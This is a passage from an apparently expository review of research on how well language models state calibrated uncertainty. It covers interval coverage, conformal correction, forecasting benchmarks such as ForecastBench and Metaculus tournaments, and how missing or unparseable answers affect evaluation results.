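| GPT-4o | 1.86 | 3.31 | 1.10 |
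| Llama-3-70B | 2.76 | 4.56 | 1.13 |

The smaller Llama-3-8B did far worse because it confused units. Only o3-mini did better than an estimate from five observations in any column, and only narrowly. Differences between the columns don't necessarily reflect how much knowledge the models have of each subject, because five observations give a better estimate, and so a harder baseline to beat, when a group's members are alike.

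Renda and colleagues also counted how often the mean of o4-mini's distribution was closer to the truth than the sample estimate.

| Observations in the sample | Health | Jobs | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74.3% | 37.0% | 50.8% |
| 10 | 59.5% | 21.7% | 50.8% |
| 20 | 47.3% | 13.0% | 49.2% |
| 30 | 37.8% | 8.7% | 50.8% |

The paper's summary is that a model's estimate is worth about five observations, but the number varies widely by subject. By this measure, o4-mini's estimates were worth between 10 and 20 observations on health and fewer than five on jobs. On finance, extra observations hardly improved the sample's estimate, perhaps because a few companies raise so much money that even 30 companies give a poor estimate of the average. A win rate alone also isn't enough to judge a model. On health, o4-mini was closer than five observations about three quarters of the time, but its CRPS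 was 17% worse, so it must sometimes have been badly wrong.

To check calibration, the researchers divided each distribution into four equally probable parts, each of which should contain the true value 25% of the time. For every model, the true value fell in the lowest part too often, which means the models tended to overestimate. On finance, it also fell too often in the highest part, so the distributions were too narrow. Even the best models needed about three standard deviations either side of the mean to capture 80% of the true finance values, compared with 1.3 for a calibrated normal distribution. On jobs, the distributions tended to be too wide.

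It made little difference whether o4-mini and GPT-4o gave parameters, five quantiles, or a mean and a standard deviation. The method mattered a great deal for opinions and moral judgments, but the largest gap there was between stated distributions and repeated answers, and all three methods here ask for a stated distribution. Asking for parameters can lead to errors of scale. The parameter $\mu$ of a log-normal distribution is the natural logarithm of the median, so a model that writes 30 for a price of about \$30 has put the median at about \$10 trillion. The prompt warned against this mistake.

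### 99% intervals that are right 65% of the time

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested intervals with FermiEval, a set of rough-estimation questions such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about $10^{13}$). The answers are powers of ten, and the model gives the lowest and highest plausible exponent. On average, the 99% intervals from three small commercial models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, contained the right exponent only 65% of the time.

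The requested confidence level had almost no effect on GPT-4o-mini's interval coverage, which was 63% when the prompt asked for 90% intervals, 59% for 95% and 64% for 99%.

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven larger and newer models for 400 statistics on health, personality and jobs, and found that these models were also overconfident. Their 95% intervals contained the true value between 9 and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 42.6% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 9.5%. More reasoning did not consistently improve the results.

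The prompt's wording may have made these results worse. The example prompt asks for a "95% confidence interval", which usually describes a survey's sampling error. A model that gave the margin of error for a survey of thousands of people would write a very narrow interval, however unsure it was of the figure itself. Renda and colleagues avoided this by telling models to express their uncertainty about the true population value.

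### Conformal correction

Epstein and colleagues corrected the intervals with conformal prediction, which measures how far a model's past intervals missed and widens new ones accordingly. It treats the model as a black box and works as follows:

1. Collect $n$ questions with known answers and have the model give an interval for each.
2. For each question, calculate $s = \max(l-y,\ y-u)$. This is the distance by which the interval missed, or a negative number if the truth was inside.
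3. Sort these values from smallest to largest and take the one in position $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up.
4. Move both ends of every new interval outwards by that amount.

With 500 labelled questions and a 99% target, step 3 selects position 496, the fifth-largest value. If that value is three powers of ten, the interval widens by that much at each end, so $10^4$ to $10^6$ becomes $10^1$ to $10^9$. A 99% target requires at least 99 labelled questions, and a 90% target requires at least nine.

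If the new questions come from the same source as the labelled ones, the corrected intervals contain the truth at least 99% of the time on average. This guarantee doesn't cover a different mix of questions, a limitation Molas also pointed out for classifiers. It also doesn't apply to each type of question separately, because every interval widens by the same amount, whether the question is easy or hard.

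The correction brought coverage close to its target for all three models. The 54% fall in the Winkler score given in the abstract matches the result for GPT-4o-mini's 99% intervals, where the score fell from 237.57 to 108.98. The average fall across the three models was 59% for 99% intervals, but only 28% for 95% intervals and 25% for 90% intervals.

Even the corrected scores are poor. The vast majority of answers in a larger pool of these questions lie between $10^{-20}$ and $10^{40}$. Someone who gave that range every time, without reading the question, would score 60 plus a penalty for the rare misses. That total might be no worse than the corrected models' average of 119. Epstein and colleagues don't report such a baseline.

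Hobor and colleagues used a version that multiplies each interval's width instead of adding a constant, so wider intervals grow by more. This suits statistics on very different scales, and it brought coverage near 95% in most cases. But they set aside only 30% of the answers for calibration, at most 30 per dataset. With 30 answers and a 95% target, the rule selects the worst miss, so that one answer determines how much all the other intervals grow.

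### Do models neglect the tails?

Epstein and colleagues offer a "perception tunnel" as the explanation. They assume that a model has inferred a reasonable distribution for the answer but treats a random slice of it as the whole each time it responds. If the slice holds a share $\beta$ of the probability, a 99% interval calculated from it holds only $0.99\beta$. With $\beta = 0.65$, coverage would be 59, 62 and 64% for the three confidence levels. GPT-4o-mini's 63, 59 and 64% fit this within the noise of 500 questions, but they would fit equally well if the requested level had no effect on the model's intervals.

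More specifically, the theory predicts that the lowest and highest bounds stated across many responses will together recover the full interval, because the slice changes from one response to the next. Epstein and colleagues prove that this prediction follows from their assumption, but they don't test it on a model.

Their other correction provides some support. They built intervals from GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities for each exponent, and coverage rose to 85, 89 and 90%, although these 99% intervals still missed the true value one time in ten. The increase suggests that the token probabilities include unlikely answers that the stated intervals leave out, but the researchers also fitted a temperature, which may have contributed.

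Evidence from other tasks is mixed. In *CausalDS* (2026), twelve models estimated the size of causal effects. Of their 95% intervals that missed the true value, 72% had roughly the right centre but were too narrow, as the theory would predict. In *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026), models predicted how well algorithms would perform. Their ranges were 8 to 27 times wider than the true confidence intervals, but median coverage was only 13.9% because the ranges were in the wrong place. Restoring the tails would be an inefficient way to fix a badly centred distribution.

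### Forecasts of quantities in the news

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models' intervals for quantities that were still unknown when the models' training data ended. Its 1,000 questions, based on news articles, cover quantities such as the size of the 2025 silver shortage. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the documented knowledge cutoffs of all 11 models.

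The models answered with the question alone, with a short background text, or with a tool for searching about 320,000 news articles. The table shows the coverage of 90% intervals for eight of the models when they could search.

| Model | Interval coverage |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
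| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

All of these models were overconfident, but much less so than the models in the two previous experiments. Qin and Andriushchenko report that newer models had better coverage than their predecessors from the same company. For OpenAI, however, the coverage of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 differed by only 0.7 percentage points, which is within sampling error, and GPT-5.1 had the better interval score.

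That score is the Winkler score calculated on logarithms. It depends on ratios, so questions about billions don't dominate the average. But it is very sensitive to unit errors. If the answer is 5,000,000 and a model writes "4 to 6", meaning millions, the penalty is about 273 with natural logarithms. One such mistake in every 100 questions would add almost 3 to the average, and GPT-5.4's average was 7.32. Most models had coverage above 80% when the answer was between 1 and 10, but most had coverage below 65% when it was above 100,000. Unit errors might explain part of this difference.

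The models widened their intervals on questions where their estimates were further off, and when the prompt asked for a higher confidence level, but not by enough. Naming a level still helped. When the prompt didn't specify 90%, GPT-5.4's coverage dropped from 75% to 68% and its score worsened from 7.32 to 11.44.

### Does more information help?

Background text generally improved coverage and the interval score. Qin and Andriushchenko report that search helped further, mainly for open-weight models such as GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2. Search may have reduced coverage for some of the stronger models. GPT-5.1's coverage was 76.0 to 78.4% with background text alone, depending on its reasoning setting, and 74.6% with search. Sonnet 4.5's coverage was 69.9 to 72.7% with background text alone and 68.0% with search.

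In a small test by Hobor and colleagues, web search worsened the estimates of two models that could already answer fairly well. The median error rose by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro and by 140% for Sonnet 4.5. It fell by about half for GPT-5.2, but with only 32 questions this could be chance. In *Predictive Credit* (2026), giving the model fuller information about machine-learning experiments widened its intervals for the results without improving coverage. Its 80% intervals contained the result 49% of the time, compared with 51% when it had only a description.

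More reasoning helped with the news questions. Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% at the low setting to 73% at the high one, although GPT-5.1 did best at the medium setting. The result differs from that of Hobor and colleagues, perhaps because the models had background text to reason from.

### Simulated worlds and underestimated growth

A real event happens only once, so we can't observe the full distribution of what might have happened. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by using simulations. They run a strategy game, or a simulated city or epidemic, up to some point, give the model a report on the state of the simulation and ask for quantiles of later values. Then they continue the simulation from the same point 1,000 times with different random numbers.

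Among the 24 models they tested, more capable ones gave better quantiles in all three simulations. The results were still weak, especially in the strategy game, where the 90% intervals contained between 22% and 77% of the simulated values. A simple rule that added the typical change from other games to the current value beat every model, though it had the advantage of using games the models hadn't seen. But in the epidemic simulation, a standard set of equations using only the information in the report beat 17 of the 24 models. The researchers used the lowest reasoning setting where they could, so the models might do better with more reasoning.

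The main error in the game was underestimating growth. A value should exceed its 75% quantile a quarter of the time, but in forecasts 150 turns ahead this happened 55.8% of the time. The same error appeared in forecasts of historical US measles cases, where values exceeded the 75% quantile 82.3% of the time at 20 weeks ahead.

Neglected tails can't explain this. Under the assumptions of the perception tunnel, the truth exceeds the stated 75% quantile with probability $0.5 - 0.25\beta$, which is at most 50%. The distributions must have been too low as a whole, so extending both ends equally would widen the lower side unnecessarily.

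### Reading quantiles from a model's internal activity

A language model that predicts the next value in a series of numbers has an implicit distribution over that value, and estimating it normally takes many samples. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, estimated it from the model's internal activity instead. They gave Llama-2-7B a series and took the vectors that its last eight layers computed at the final token, before it generated any digit of its answer. A probe, which is a small separate network, predicted seven quantiles from those vectors. For each quantile, it predicted the order of magnitude and then the value at that scale, because ordinary training would concentrate on the largest numbers.

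The researchers trained the probe by minimizing the pinball loss against 100 answers drawn from Llama for each series. On new synthetic series, the probe's 90% intervals contained about 91% of Llama's own answers. On real data, such as birth counts and airline passengers, the figure was 88.5% when the training data included series from the same datasets, 82.1% for datasets the probe hadn't seen and 67.7% when it had trained only on synthetic series.

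These percentages measure agreement with Llama's answers, not with the true values. If Llama's answers nearly all lie between 10 and 12 while the true next value is often 15, a probe that matches Llama perfectly will still return 10 to 12. Piskorz and colleagues compared single predictions with the true next values. The probe's estimate of the mean had a squared error of 0.0562, almost the same as the 0.0555 for the average of Llama's sampled answers, and matching the probe took 20 to 25 samples. But they don't report how often the intervals contained the true value, so anyone using the intervals for forecasts would still need labelled data to check and correct them.

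The method also requires access to a model's internal activity and a new probe for each model. It recovers the distribution a model would sample from, which for instruction-tuned models can be very different from the distribution they would output if asked for one.

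## Future events: calibration as forecasters improved

A forecast for a yes-or-no question is the smallest possible distribution, with one probability for each of two outcomes. Nobody knows the answer when the model responds, so the model cannot have learned it in training, whereas researchers can rarely be sure of this with opinion polls and exam questions.

Some researchers use backtesting instead, asking about past events that happened after a model's training data ends. This gives results immediately, but it is easy to get wrong. Documented cutoff dates can be inaccurate, later training can add newer information, and a search tool may return an article written after the event. Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of research by the forecasting website Metaculus and others, cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier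 score between models told to act as if they didn't know an outcome and models that had no knowledge of it.

### How ForecastBench scores a forecast

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark whose questions are all about future events. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it and releases new questions every two weeks. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites (for example, whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030). A program generates the other half from public datasets (for example, whether riots in the Philippines will exceed their recent average). Each dataset question requires probabilities for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

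The benchmark uses the single-probability Brier score, on which always forecasting 50% gets 0.25. For comparison, 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting geopolitical events) answered 200 of the questions in 2024. The benchmark uses each group's median forecast.

Later models answered different questions, which may have been easier or harder, so the Institute now adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due from the forecast's score. On dataset questions, it uses a regression to estimate every forecaster's skill and every question's difficulty together. The Institute then adds back the average difficulty to return scores to the usual scale.

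The superforecasters' market questions show how this works. According to Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, 57 of them had resolved by August 2026. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100, a difference of −0.017. Adding the average difficulty of all market questions, 0.077, gives an adjusted score of 0.060. Since March 2026 the Institute has published this as a Brier Index:

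$$100\left(1-\sqrt{\text{adjusted Brier score}}\right)$$

That comes to 75.6 on an index where 100 is perfect and a constant 50% forecast scores 50. The index changes with the pool of questions, so only results from the same date are comparable. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 because newer questions had raised the average difficulty score. Their two-year-old forecasts hadn't changed.

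### From GPT-4 to probable parity

The table gives Brier scores from three dates. The superforecasters made all their predictions in 2024, so the changes in their column come from changes in the scoring and in which questions were included.

| Results | Models or systems | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, unadjusted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.122 | 0.096 |
| October 2025, adjusted | GPT-4 0.131, GPT-4.5 0.101 | 0.081 |
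| August 2026, adjusted, market questions only | Cassi 0.055 | 0.060 |

In 2024 the best model was about as accurate as the public, whose median forecast scored 0.121. A year later several models had overtaken the public. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger estimated in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best models were improving by 0.016 a year and would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

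In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top AI system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind (p = 0.14 to 0.16). This doesn't prove that there is no difference, and the Institute calls the results more consistent with parity than with AI superiority. The evidence for AI was stronger on dataset questions, where 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard.

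Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison measures improving systems against a fixed human baseline from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the result, but the Institute accepts that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. The Institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

### What search, aggregation and market prices add

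The systems at parity do much more than answer a prompt. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters the results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final probability.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a similar system, calls effective search arguably the most critical component. In ForecastBench's first results, news articles hadn't improved the models' forecasts, but those models received only one batch of articles. Newer systems can search again after reading what they find. In an autumn 2025 Metaculus tournament, the five best bots with additions like this beat simpler versions by 5 to 11 points per question. Models were improving by about 0.9 points a month at the time, so the additions were worth roughly six to twelve months of progress.

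Metaculus also tests models in simple bots that search once, make five forecasts with the same prompt and combine them. Its scale sets GPT-4o at 0. In June 2026, Metaculus listed OpenAI's o3 at 13.6, GPT-5.1 at 16.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 19.5, compared with 36.0 for its professional forecasters. Newer models didn't always score higher, as GPT-5.2 scored 13.4, below both o3 and GPT-5.1.

For market questions, the prompt on ForecastBench's main leaderboard includes the market price from about ten days before forecasts are due. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and it submitted the exact price for 26 of 122 questions. Much of its good score on these questions therefore comes from the market traders' forecasts.

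Dominus calculated that submitting the market price would earn a Brier Index of 70.9. When the Institute ran models without search tools, their median score was 68.1 with the price in the prompt and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always answering 50%. Of 527 forecasters with enough resolved market questions, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price they saw. After correction for the number of tests, none was significantly more accurate. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, at 76.6 and 75.6.

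### Bots against professionals on the same questions

Metaculus's tournaments avoid the frozen baseline, because ten professionals and the bots forecast the same questions at the same time. If a team of bots gives probability $p_b$ to what actually happens and the professionals give it $p_h$, the bots' head-to-head score on a yes-or-no or multiple-choice question is

$$100\,\ln\frac{p_b}{p_h}$$

A negative score means the professionals did better. The ten best bots averaged −11.3 and −8.9 in the last two quarters of 2024, then −17.7 and −20.0 in the first two of 2025. The gap almost closed in 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −1.25 for spring and −0.26 for summer. The p-value for the summer result, 0.935, implies a 95% interval of roughly −7 to 6. Either side could therefore have a modest lead, but the interval excludes a gap like the one in mid-2025.

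Multiple-choice questions had been the bots' weakest type. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus found that the bots' scores averaged −32.9 on 17 multiple-choice questions, −23.2 on 21 numeric questions and −14.8 on 55 yes-or-no questions. By the formula above, −32.9 means the bots typically gave the correct option 28% less probability than the professionals did. Metaculus notes that these samples are small.

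The spring 2026 tournament also included multiple-choice questions, such as a four-option one in *FutureEval Spring Results* about where March 2026 would rank among the warmest Marches on record. If such questions again made up about 18% of the total, a gap of 32.9 points on them would have lowered the overall average by 6 points. The actual average was −1.25, so the bots must have narrowed that gap or pulled ahead on other questions.

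The near-parity result is for a team of the best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. Bots did better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to the public, where they held five of the top ten places in August 2026. De Neufville, who works with one of the competing companies, considers the Cup result weaker evidence than a strict head-to-head contest (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

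### Better calibration or better discrimination?

A Brier score can improve because a forecaster's probabilities become more honest about its uncertainty or because the forecaster gets better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, which is called discrimination. If we group forecasts by the probability given, the score splits exactly into three parts:

$$\underbrace{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}(f_m-o_m)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}(o_m-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{base rate}}$$

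Here $f_m$ is the probability given to the events in group $m$, $o_m$ is the share of those events that happened, and $\bar{o}$ is the share of all events that happened.

Suppose 20 of 100 events happen. A forecaster who always says 20% is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, and gets a Brier score of 0.16. A better forecaster gives 5% to 80 events, of which four happen, and 80% to the other 20, of which 16 happen. The calibration error is still 0, but discrimination is 0.09, so the score falls to 0.07. If this forecaster rounded every probability to 0 or 100%, calibration error would add only 0.01 to the score. In this example, a forecaster gains far more from learning to separate likely events from unlikely ones than from correcting its overconfidence.

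The Institute's progress reports give only total scores, so they don't show how much each part of the score improved. Platt scaling, which corrects probabilities without adding any knowledge about the events, gives a rough indication. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the method improved bots' Brier scores in early 2025 by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. In another experiment in the review, a system's score improved from 0.0999 to 0.0934.

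GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 by 0.030 on ForecastBench. If GPT-4's calibration error was about as large as the bots', eliminating it entirely would explain about half of that gain, and the rest would have to come from discrimination. However, the bots answered different questions, and some of GPT-4.5's discrimination came from the market price. There is good evidence that newer models forecast better, but not yet that they are better calibrated about future events.

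### Conditional questions

Policymakers often want to know what would happen if they took some action. A question of this kind can be scored only if the condition comes true. If each condition has a 5% chance of coming true, only about 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 conditional questions can be scored.

Karger and colleagues came close to testing this in 2024 by asking models for the probabilities of all four combinations of two events. Dividing the probability that both happen by the probability of one gives a conditional probability. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 0.130. The superforecasters did better, scoring 0.076, even though the researchers calculated their answers by treating the two events as independent, which probably understates their ability.

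Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that about a year earlier the Institute tested models on conditional questions and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. A new benchmark is under way. Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what effect a policy would have. For example, a bad economy might help the Democrats win an election and then continue afterwards, so a downturn could be more likely if they win, even though they didn't cause it.

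Simulations can separate the effect of conditional wording from the effect of a real change, because researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and let both versions continue. In the strategy game used by Lee and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on ordinary questions, 0.165 when the prompt had conditional wording but no real change, and 0.360 when a civilization's government became a republic. The wording alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the higher score, but the experiment tried only two kinds of change, and Lee and colleagues describe it as a demonstration.

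### Rare events and long horizons

Calibration on rare events is hard to check, even with hundreds of forecasts. Suppose a model gives 500 unrelated events a 1% chance each, and five of them happen. The observed rate matches the forecast exactly, but five would not be very surprising if the true chance were 0.5% or 2%. The Brier score hardly helps, because errors in probabilities near zero barely change it. Saying 1% when the true chance is 0.1% raises the expected score by 0.009², or less than 0.0001.

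The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) presents forecasts that can't be checked this way. Four leading models estimated the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity. Their median estimate was 0.01% for the next 12 months and 6% by 2050. Individual models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), and a panel of human experts gave 2%. Good scores on common events can't show which of these estimates is most accurate.

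Repeated surprises in the same direction suggest that a forecaster is poorly calibrated, though a single surprise proves little. Alexander notes that in summer 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. AI did solve one of these famous open problems in mathematics. He describes this as part of a pattern in which forecasters underestimate AI progress every year.

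Testing calibration over long horizons takes years as well as enough cases. ForecastBench's dataset questions have no horizon between one year and three. Its first forecasts date from July 2024, so no three-year forecast can be scored before July 2027, when the models that made the first ones will be long out of date.

In Lee and colleagues' simulated games, where outcomes are known quickly, the average Brier score of nine models rose from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.287 at 150 turns and was 0.264 at 210. A constant forecast of 50% would have done better at 150 and 210 turns. The models could answer questions about the current state of the game almost perfectly, so misreading the game report doesn't explain their errors. They also underestimated the risk that a civilization's treasury would collapse. At the longest horizons, about half of the outcomes fell below the models' 10th-percentile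 forecasts.

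## What unanswered scenarios do to the results

A researcher can score a distribution only if the model returns one. When asked for proportions, Qwen-3-32B gave usable ones for only 81 of the 144 moral scenarios that Dillion and colleagues used, so its average score for that method covers little more than half of the set. The table shows how many scenarios each model answered.

| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 | Qwen-3-32B |
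|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 144 | 144 | 144 | 144 |
| Mean + SD | 144 | 143 | 141 | 132 |
| Expanded moments | 138 | 143 | 144 | 142 |
| Hybrid | 144 | 143 | 144 | 138 |
| Proportions | 143 | 143 | 144 | 81 |

Qwen's answer rate for proportions was 56%, while every other rate in the table is above 90%. Repeated sampling has an advantage here because it makes 500 requests per scenario, which leaves plenty of ratings even if many requests fail.

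### What counted as an answer

Dillion and colleagues accepted a reply if software could read it in the requested format and its values were within the allowed range. For proportions, the reply also had to give a non-negative probability for each of the nine ratings. The criteria they list don't require the probabilities to sum to 1, although the prompt included that instruction.

If a reply failed, the researchers sent the same request once more. They kept the more complete of the valid replies, and if neither contained what a method needed, they recorded the scenario as missing for that method. The retry may not have helped much, because these requests used a temperature of 0, at which the same prompt usually produces nearly the same reply, and the researchers don't mention raising it for the second attempt.

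The mean-plus-SD method seems to have needed two successful replies. Its short prompt asks only for the standard deviation, so the mean must have come from elsewhere, probably the longer questionnaire. GPT-5 completed that questionnaire for all 144 scenarios but has no mean-plus-SD result for three of them, presumably because it didn't give a usable standard deviation.

The paper doesn't include a reason why Qwen's proportions failed so often, but the prompt suggests two possible causes. It lists the labels −4 to 4 without the quotation marks that JSON requires. If Qwen copied the labels as shown, a strict parser would reject the answer even if all nine proportions were there. The prompt also lacks the instruction "Do not explain", which is in the version for the family survey. If either of these was the cause, some of the 63 missing distributions were recoverable.

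### Comparing methods on the same scenarios

When either the proportions or the mean-plus-SD distribution was missing, the hybrid method used the other alone. This happened often for Qwen, which had proportions for 81 scenarios, a mean and standard deviation for 132, and at least one of the two for 138. It therefore had both for 75 scenarios (81 + 132 − 138). The other 63 hybrid results use only one of the two, with 57 using the mean-plus-SD distribution and six using the proportions.

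Dillion and colleagues checked whether missing scenarios had distorted the comparison by repeating it with, for each model, only the scenarios it had answered under all five methods. The results hardly changed for GPT-3.5 (138 scenarios), GPT-4o-mini (143) and GPT-5 (141). Qwen had 73 scenarios left.

| Method (Qwen-3-32B) | TVD, all answered | TVD, matched 73 | EMD, all answered | EMD, matched 73 |
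|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.63 | 0.61 | 1.16 | 1.10 |
| Mean + SD | 0.37 | 0.39 | 1.02 | 1.14 |
| Expanded moments | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Hybrid | 0.39 | 0.41 | 1.15 | 1.35 |
| Proportions | 0.55 | 0.54 | 1.92 | 1.95 |

The methods keep the same order by TVD, but by EMD repeated sampling rises from fourth place to second, ahead of the mean and standard deviation. The hybrid had looked better than it was because of the fallback. On matched results it gets much worse, from 1.15 to 1.35, because each one is a true average that includes Qwen's poor proportions.

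Averages across models also depend on how the models are weighted. Over all answered scenarios, proportions had an average EMD of 1.32, clearly worse than the 1.22 for repeated sampling. In the matched comparison, the figures are 1.24 and 1.22, but the gap is smaller because Qwen counts for less. The 1.32 is an average with each model weighted equally, while the 1.24 is an average over scenarios, and Qwen supplies only 73 of the 495 results. With equal weights, the matched figure for proportions would be 1.33.

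### Which failures a researcher can repair

Unusable replies fail in different ways, and some still contain everything the model was asked for.

| Failure | Repair that adds no data |
|---|---|
| Extra text or unquoted labels around readable numbers | Use a more tolerant parser |
| Percentages instead of fractions | Divide all of them by 100 |
| A sum slightly above or below 1 | Rescale |
| One option missing, the rest sum to less than 1 | Give it the remainder |
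| Several options missing, the rest sum to less than 1 | None |
| A negative probability | None |
| Output budget used up before the answer | Run again with a larger budget |
| Refusal | None |

Rescaling probabilities to sum to 1 is harmless when their sum is off only because of rounding. Nine probabilities rounded to two decimals can each be off by up to 0.005, so their sum can be off by up to 0.045. Rounding can't explain a sum of 1.6, such as 80, 40, 30 and 10%. Rescaling would turn these into 50, 25, 19 and 6%, but the original numbers may be ratings of how plausible each option is, and nobody can tell whether the model would have given the rescaled numbers. Assigning the remainder to a missing option also assumes that the stated numbers are parts of a total of 1.

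Replacing a negative probability with 0, or a refusal with an even split, puts the researcher's number in place of the model's. The hybrid's fallback is a milder form of this problem because the substitute comes from the same model.

Running out of output tokens mostly affects models that reason before they answer. In *General Decision Models*, reasoning and answer share one token budget, so a model can use it up before it answers. This probably happened to the small Qwen3.5-4B on a set of division problems with answers rounded to a whole number. With reasoning, it got 72% of the problems exactly right and came within 1 on 73%. A model that gets so many exactly right should rarely miss the others by more than 1, so most of the remaining 27% were probably missing answers, which count as wrong. The other three reasoning models came within 1 every time.

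A rerun with a larger budget would recover some of the missing answers without inventing any, but every model should get the same budget so that the comparison is fair.

### What constrained decoding guarantees

Constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the format, prevents some of these failures. A complete reply is then certain to be readable and to contain every required label, and a strict enough format can also rule out negative numbers. But the numbers may still be inaccurate or have the wrong sum, and the reply may still be cut off at the token limit.

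Constrained decoding can also hide refusals. It forces a model that would have declined to answer to write numbers, and the reply doesn't show that the model would have declined. The answer rate rises to 100%, but some of the added distributions may mean very little.

Constrained decoding can even change the estimates. Suppose a model samples its estimate of a share and is equally likely to begin with "4" or "6". After "4", it writes "40" 20% of the time and otherwise "4 in 10", which is invalid in the required format. After "6", it writes "60" 80% of the time and otherwise "6 in 10", which is also invalid. Without the constraint, 10% of all replies are a valid 40 and 40% are a valid 60, so 80% of the valid replies are 60. Constrained decoding allows both first digits and blocks only the invalid text after them, so half of its replies are 40. Asking again until the reply is valid would preserve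 the original one-to-four ratio of 40s to 60s.

A researcher could measure the size of this effect by running the same questions with and without the constraint and comparing the distributions for the questions answered in both runs.

A decision model such as SII-Decision always returns a complete distribution, but rescaling the labels' token probabilities hides how much probability the labels originally had. Labels with 60% and 30% become 67% and 33%, and so do labels with 0.06% and 0.03%, even though the model was almost certain to write something else when the probabilities were that low. The total probability on the valid labels is therefore worth reporting as a kind of answer rate. Hu and colleagues checked this total for the base models in SimBench and found values as high as 98% even for Qwen2.5-0.5B, one of the smallest.

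A valid choice can still be a bad one. In an experiment in *General Decision Models*, an agent handled customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. It completed 66.1% of the tasks when Jev picked each action from the list of available ones, and 77.6% when a language model picked the actions itself. Some of the runs with Jev failed because it chose an unsuitable action, and others because the language model then filled in the action's details wrongly.

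### Are the answered scenarios easier?

Answers probably don't go missing at random, so the average over the answered scenarios may not be a fair estimate for the whole set. Hard problems take more reasoning, so they exhaust the budget more often. Models may also refuse most often on contested subjects, where human answers are hardest to predict. In both cases, that average would overstate how well the model does on the whole set.

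Qwen's missing proportions don't fit this pattern neatly. It gave usable proportions for 47 of the 72 rewritten scenarios but only 34 of the 72 older ones, which models generally predicted better. With the mean and standard deviation method, Qwen's EMD was 1.14 on the 73 matched scenarios, and the published averages imply about 0.87 on the other 59 it answered, so the matched scenarios were harder. With repeated sampling, they were slightly easier, at 1.10 compared with an implied 1.22 on the rest. Because a scenario's difficulty can depend on the method, a researcher can't correct for the missing scenarios by assuming that they were all harder.

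People leave questions unanswered too. In the family survey, Llama made 576,000 predictions for individual participants, but Dillion and colleagues could compare only 547,419 of them with a real answer. Participants presumably skipped most of the questions behind the other 5%. The human distributions also describe only the people who answered, so the prompts gave the model the number of valid respondents.

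### How far the missing scenarios could move the average

Even without any assumption about the missing scenarios, it is possible to limit their effect, because TVD can't be below 0 or above 1. If $a$ is the answer rate and $m$ is the average TVD on the answered scenarios, the average over all scenarios lies between

$$a\,m \quad\text{and}\quad a\,m + (1-a)$$

Suppose a model answers 81 of 144 scenarios with an average TVD of 0.30, so the TVDs for those scenarios sum to 81 × 0.30 = 24.3. If it had predicted the other 63 perfectly, the average over all 144 would be 24.3/144, or about 0.17. If it had put all its probability on ratings that nobody chose, with a TVD of 1 for each, the average would be (24.3 + 63)/144, or about 0.61. The width of this range always equals the share of unanswered scenarios, here 63/144 or about 0.44, regardless of how well the model predicted the ones it answered.

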